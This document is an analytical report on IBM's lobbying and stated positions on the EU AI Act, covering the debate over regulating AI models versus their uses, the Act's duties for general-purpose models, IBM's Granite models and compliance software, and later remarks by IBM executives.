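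The available spending figures are of little use for assessing IBM's lobbying in 2023. LobbyFacts' *IBM Corporation (IBM)*, which uses data from the EU Transparency Register, shows that IBM declared lobbying costs of €1.75 million to just under €2 million for 2020, and the equivalent of 6.75 full-time lobbyists. It also lists 124 meetings with the Commission. These figures cover everything IBM lobbied on, including privacy, cybersecurity and digital taxes, and LobbyFacts warns that IBM may have over-declared its costs. The data stop in September 2021, and a search found no comparable figure for 2023.

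IBM does not seem to have been among the heaviest lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered in 2023, up to mid-October, and 185 of these were with companies and trade associations. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most. IBM was not on Euronews's (2025) list of the ten biggest technology lobbying spenders in Brussels. Its influence through associations would not appear under its name in either count.

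### What critics said, and how industry answered

The central objection to regulating only use is that some risks arise during training. The Mozilla Foundation argued that such risks can be inherent to the model. Bruegel gave the example of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI knew that the training data had language biases, because more than 60% of websites are in English. A bank in Lisbon that used the model to read loan applications might find that it misunderstood more of those in Portuguese. OpenAI could foresee that kind of problem without knowing anything about the bank.

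The three governments argued that the risk lies in the application. They were right that a model's bias matters far more in a loan decision than in a birthday poem. But even if the size of the harm depends on the use, the company using the model may not be best placed to prevent it. If a hundred banks build on the same model, one good test by its maker could replace a hundred weaker tests by the banks.

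The BSA statement made a better objection to the tiers, which was that the criteria for "high-impact" models had no clear link to the risk of the systems built on them. A small model inside popular recruitment software might indeed harm more people than a much larger one used mostly to write poems. DigitalEurope's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a statement by a different group of associations, said that nobody could measure "high-impact" at all. Bruegel defended measures such as data sources and computing power as practical, because regulators can know them before a model's release and they probably have some relation to its later importance.

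Mozilla also argued that small companies might have to fix flaws that were in the model from the start, and that they sometimes could not. BSA and its co-signatories wanted the Act to set up a formal way for model makers to tell deployers about capabilities and limitations, while DigitalEurope wanted companies to divide responsibilities among themselves. Information about the model would help the bank choose another one or test for a known weakness, but it would not let the bank retrain the model. IBM's own principle supports Mozilla's argument here. Montgomery wrote to the senators that rules should target the entities "best equipped to remediate problems", and for a flaw that comes from training, that is usually the model's maker.

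The plan for codes of conduct drew separate criticism from Open Future, whose *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) called "mandatory self-regulation" a contradiction in terms and argued that even rich companies avoid the cost of transparency unless the law requires it. Ten days earlier, the three governments had argued in their paper that the EU should not impose untested rules and could add sanctions later. A Stanford study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory had already provided some evidence for Open Future's view, finding that model makers rarely disclosed enough about their data, computing power and deployment. IBM partly agreed with Open Future, since it had asked Congress to make disclosure compulsory.

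Corporate Europe Observatory's main criticism was that regulating how AI is used, rather than the models themselves, benefits the companies that make models. It obtained the minutes of a March 2023 meeting at which Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Under such a rule, it argued, only companies that turn models into specific applications would have to comply. It directed this criticism at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, but IBM had used similar wording since 2020. IBM also had a similar interest, because in May 2023 it had announced watsonx, a platform on which customers train, adapt and deploy AI models.

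Industry argued that rules on models would hurt European developers most. In an open letter, 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. DigitalEurope cited Commission data showing that a firm with 50 employees could spend well over €300,000 to bring one AI product to market under the Act. That figure is a weak argument against duties for model makers, because it describes the cost to a company selling an AI product. Such a company may well be building on someone else's model, and could save money if the model's maker did more of the testing.

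The concern about small model developers was more serious, but the tiers partly addressed it. Corporate Europe Observatory cited an estimate by The Future Society, a research group, that the top tier would cover about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. If IBM fell outside that group, the Spanish plan would have burdened its largest rivals more than IBM. IBM had a commercial reason to resist Article 28b, but not necessarily to resist the tiers that replaced it.

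## IBM's verdict on the final Act

The European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024, and IBM praised it as a risk-based law. Most of the Act fits that description, because its bans, high-risk requirements and chatbot duty depend on what an AI system is for. But the final text also has a chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, roughly what the negotiators had called foundation models. The duties in that chapter apply to a model regardless of how customers use it, although IBM had argued since 2020 that the law should not regulate the technology itself.

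### What the Act requires of model makers

*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, counts 25 requirements for makers of GPAI models. How many apply depends on whether the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, and on whether its maker releases it under an open-source licence.

| Kind of model | What its provider must do |
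|---|---|
| GPAI model in general | Write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data |
| Open model without systemic risk | Adopt the copyright policy and publish the training-data summary, but not supply the documentation |
| Model with systemic risk, open or not | Meet all the duties in the first row, and also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks |

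The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Regulators can also put a model below this threshold in the top tier on other grounds, such as its evaluation results or its number of business users. Bommasani and colleagues cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI that eight models from seven developers, none of them IBM, were above the threshold in August 2024.

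Below the top tier, nearly all the duties are about disclosure, and only the training-data summary has to be public. These duties are close to what Montgomery asked the US Congress to require in 2023. The top tier's duties are harder to reconcile with IBM's position, because a company must test a model and reduce its risks before any customer has chosen a use for it.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for existing ones, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

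### Where IBM's Granite models fall

IBM's foundation models are called Granite. In the *IBM Transparency Report*, which the Stanford research centre CRFM compiled from the company's answers, IBM estimated that training Granite 3.0 8B took 5.66 × 10^23 operations, about one-eighteenth of the threshold. The whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took 5.3 × 10^24, about half the threshold.

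IBM's newer models are larger. According to DataNorth's *IBM Releases Granite 4.1*, the biggest Granite 4.1 model has 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and IBM trained the family on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training the biggest model took roughly 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the threshold. On these figures, Granite is outside the top tier. IBM also releases the models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence, so its main duties are the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

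If the bank from the earlier examples built its loan-scoring system on Granite, it would be the provider of a high-risk system, as it would be with Watson Studio. IBM would not have to give the bank the documentation that the GPAI chapter requires for closed models. But IBM might still have to give it information under Article 25, because that article's exemption for open-source tools does not cover GPAI models.

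IBM may not have met the Act's requirement to publish a summary of its models' training data. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, lists 46 models that appear to need a public summary but for which the researchers could not find one. The list includes IBM's Granite 4.0 H, 4.1, 4.1 Vision and 4.2, along with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers call this analysis preliminary. IBM is not especially secretive about its data, and it told Stanford the names of its five largest public data sources, its web crawler and four organisations that license data to it. But the Act requires a summary that follows the AI Office's template, and the AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied.

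### What IBM praised and what it left out

In a press release on 13 March 2024, IBM (2024) quoted Montgomery commending the EU for "comprehensive, smart AI legislation". She said that the risk-based approach matched IBM's commitment to ethical AI. The company expected the Act to build trust in AI while promoting innovation and competitiveness, but said important work remained on implementation.

A few months later Montgomery and Jean-Marc Leclerc, IBM's director of EU affairs, published advice for clients in *The EU AI Act Is About to Hit the Books*. They explained the four tiers and recommended that clients inventory all their AI applications, assess the risk of each, and follow the technical standards once these exist. They also wrote that generative AI "is not classified as high risk", although "certain usage requirements" apply. This could mislead a client, because a system that uses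 a generative model to score loan applicants is high-risk. The duties in the GPAI chapter are also not usage requirements. Montgomery and Leclerc mentioned codes of conduct for GPAI models and information on training data only as things the EU was expected to publish.

IBM came closest to endorsing the Act's model-level duties in Kaye's *Roadmap to AI compliance now a top priority*, which presents the views of Ana Paula Assis, IBM's head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. She wrote that companies would have to publish summaries of copyrighted training data and that the most powerful models would undergo additional evaluations. She also wrote that IBM considered "this approach and framework appropriate", but she was referring to the Act as a whole.

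IBM's *Open, Collaborative, Competitive* (2024), a policy agenda for the EU's new political term, followed in September. On AI, IBM asked the EU to make the existing Act work and avoid unnecessary new rules. It wanted regulators to help companies comply as well as enforce the law, and companies such as IBM to be "closely associated" with drafting the codes and guidelines. It also wanted the EU to embrace open AI, which it said would benefit society more broadly than "a few big market players". IBM repeated two older requests, to treat companies that sell to businesses differently from those that sell to consumers and to prefer international standards to the EU's own technical specifications. In TechFinitive's *IBM pushes for EU to make AI open and collaborative*, Leclerc summed up the agenda by saying that, with the regulation in place, "the focus should be on ensuring it works in practice".

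IBM did not discuss in any of these documents whether the EU had been right to regulate models. It neither repeated nor withdrew Montgomery's 2023 warning against regulating generative AI separately from its applications. IBM's position suggests two reasons for this, though IBM has stated neither. The company had little to gain from reopening a settled dispute while it was asking to help write the guidelines, and the outcome was mild for IBM because the heaviest duties fell on competitors with larger models.

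### The compliance product

In the March statement, Montgomery also offered clients IBM's help in complying with the Act, "including our watsonx.governance product". The release directed readers to the web pages for that product and for IBM's consulting on AI governance.

watsonx.governance is software for keeping track of AI systems. Friedrich (2025), in *EU AI Act*, a slide presentation by an IBM standards executive, described how it works. A questionnaire helps a client find a system's risk tier. The software then collects documentation while the client develops the model, and once the system is running it logs results and watches for bias or falling accuracy. For the bank's loan-scoring system, this would take care of much of the record-keeping that the Act demands.

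IBM therefore gains from AI regulation, and has said so. When IBM (2023) announced watsonx.governance on 14 November 2023, senior vice president Kareem Yusuf said its ability to turn regulations into enforceable policies would "only become more essential" as new AI rules took hold. The product went on general sale on 5 December, according to ITPro's *IBM’s watsonx.governance promises to build trust in generative AI*. Some of Friedrich's slides matched its functions to article numbers from the draft Act, such as Article 52 for the chatbot duty, so IBM had probably been fitting the product to the law before the text was final. Assis praised the Act and promoted the product together, much as Montgomery had. In IBM's *AI will change the world*, she called the Act "a breakthrough" and recommended watsonx.governance in the next paragraph.

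Rules on use also create more customers for such a product than rules on models would. Thousands of banks, employers and hospitals may build or buy high-risk systems, while only a few companies make the most powerful models.

IBM may instead have built watsonx.governance for a policy it already held, and the dates support this reading. IBM told the Commission in 2021 that it had published principles on trust and transparency in 2018, and had then released open-source toolkits and set up an AI ethics board. Its paper on precision regulation appeared almost four years before watsonx.governance. Some of its lobbying also ran against the interests of a company that sells compliance software. In 2021 it asked for a narrower definition of AI and fewer high-risk uses in human resources, and both changes would have left fewer companies needing such software.

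So watsonx.governance cannot be why IBM first argued for regulating the use of AI. IBM still had a commercial interest in that position, because it was already selling general-purpose AI tools in 2020 and stood to gain from a law that put most duties on its customers. The product does help explain IBM's tone in 2024, when IBM could sell it to companies worried about the Act.

### Whether the Act is truly risk-based

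IBM's description of the Act as risk-based is open to dispute. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, supported risk-based regulation but argued that important provisions of the Act do not follow it. His standard is close to IBM's, since he thinks a truly risk-based law regulates "the risks of applications, not the technology itself". CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, supported his research, though he states the views are his own.

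The top tier of the GPAI chapter fails by that standard. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Ebers argued that nobody can estimate these properly for a model with no particular use, and that the Act gives companies little guidance on which risks count as systemic. He also criticised the computing threshold because smaller models can be just as risky. He attributed the threshold mainly to politics, and said France and Germany had lobbied successfully to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it. This is doubtful for Mistral at least, because Bommasani and colleagues listed Mistral Large as one of eight models above the threshold.

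Ebers's other criticisms concern the use-based tiers, the part of the Act that IBM explained to its clients. Because the Act lists high-risk uses in advance, it can classify a harmless tool as high-risk, such as one that finds duplicates in a data set, unless the provider documents that an exemption applies. A care robot that talks to elderly people, however, may escape most duties if it does not legally count as a medical device. Legislators also drew up the list with little evidence, and the Commission had acknowledged that robust data on harm from AI were scarce.

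Ebers also objected that the Act addresses risks without taking benefits into account. If an AI system diagnoses a disease more accurately than competing systems but nobody can fully explain its results, the EU's medical device rules let the manufacturer argue that the benefit outweighs the risk. He found it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument.

Ebers's criticism of the threshold is convincing, since computing power is at best a rough guide to danger. It is less clear that rules on models can never be risk-based, because some risks do arise in training, as critics had argued in 2023, and some models are more dangerous than others. Fixed lists also let a bank know before it starts work that credit scoring is high-risk, an advantage that Ebers undervalues. IBM's label is fair for the four tiers but does not describe the GPAI chapter well. Ebers thought that guidelines, codes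 of practice and standards could still correct the Act's faults, and IBM wanted to help shape them.

### The code of practice and the simplification package

The first of these documents to test IBM was the GPAI Code of Practice of July 2025, which model makers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code.

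IBM was among the first 26 companies to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Euronews reported on 1 August 2025. Meta, which launched the AI Alliance with IBM, refused. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, still lists IBM as a full signatory, whereas xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signing probably placed little burden on IBM. The safety and security chapter matters only for models with systemic risk, and the Act already exempts open models such as Granite from the documentation that the transparency chapter covers, which leaves only the copyright chapter. The signature shows that IBM was willing to work under rules for models, but not that it had come to prefer them.

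A month later, at a conference in Oslo, Friedrich described the GPAI rules as "settled and working". He was less content with the standards for high-risk systems because he thought some would be late and many drafts were too complex for industry to implement. He wanted national regulators to provide guidance for companies facing these problems, but his slides did not call for a postponement.

The Commission proposed a delay anyway in November 2025, as Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025) reported, and legislators adopted it in July 2026. The delay was part of a wider package on AI, cybersecurity and data. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that the package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

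A web search turns up no statement by IBM on the package. The software association BSA, to which IBM belongs, wanted it to go further. In January, BSA (2026) welcomed the simplification and proposed a "more capability-based approach" to GPAI models. Such an approach could address Ebers's complaint about the computing threshold, but it would still regulate the model rather than its use. By April, Valembois (2026), a policy director at BSA, was warning that the reform could become "a missed opportunity". It is unclear whether IBM shared these views.

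### Krishna's remarks in 2025 and 2026

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, has been less consistent than the company's policy papers. In October 2025, in Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, he said he wanted federal AI legislation in the United States and regretted that Congress had not passed a moratorium on state AI laws. When asked which rules the federal government should impose, he named no new ones and said existing laws, such as those on mail fraud and consumer protection, could already catch people who misuse AI. He still focused on how AI is used, but he asked for much less than IBM had in 2020, when it wanted companies to assess risks and test for bias before any harm occurred. He also left out the compulsory disclosure that Montgomery had requested in 2023.

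Krishna returned to the older argument in 2026. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he said that banking regulators "were always going to regulate the use case" of AI. But he also accepted that the US government might review AI models for national security risks, as long as each review took only days or weeks. Such a review would check the model itself rather than its use, and if a developer had to wait for the result before release, it would also resemble the licensing that Krishna had opposed in 2023.

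He made his sharpest remarks about Europe in New Delhi on 16 November 2026. Asked about AI regulation, he praised the Indian government for its restraint and said that Europe was the only place "where they regulate so hard that innovation becomes hard", according to IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026). He added that over-regulation had left Europe with "no ecosystem at all". Sandip Patel, who runs IBM's business in India and South Asia, had been milder a month earlier. In IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026), he too praised India's approach but called AI governance "very, very critical".

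Krishna did not name the AI Act and may also have had other European laws in mind, but his view is hard to reconcile with IBM's prediction in March 2024 that the Act would promote innovation. He could like the Act's design but dislike the burden it creates, and IBM's September 2024 agenda had already warned the EU against unnecessary burdens. But his claim about the ecosystem is exaggerated. Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, all European developers of AI models, had signed the same code of practice as IBM. The requirements for high-risk systems, the Act's most extensive duties on companies that use AI in products and decisions, had not yet begun to apply.
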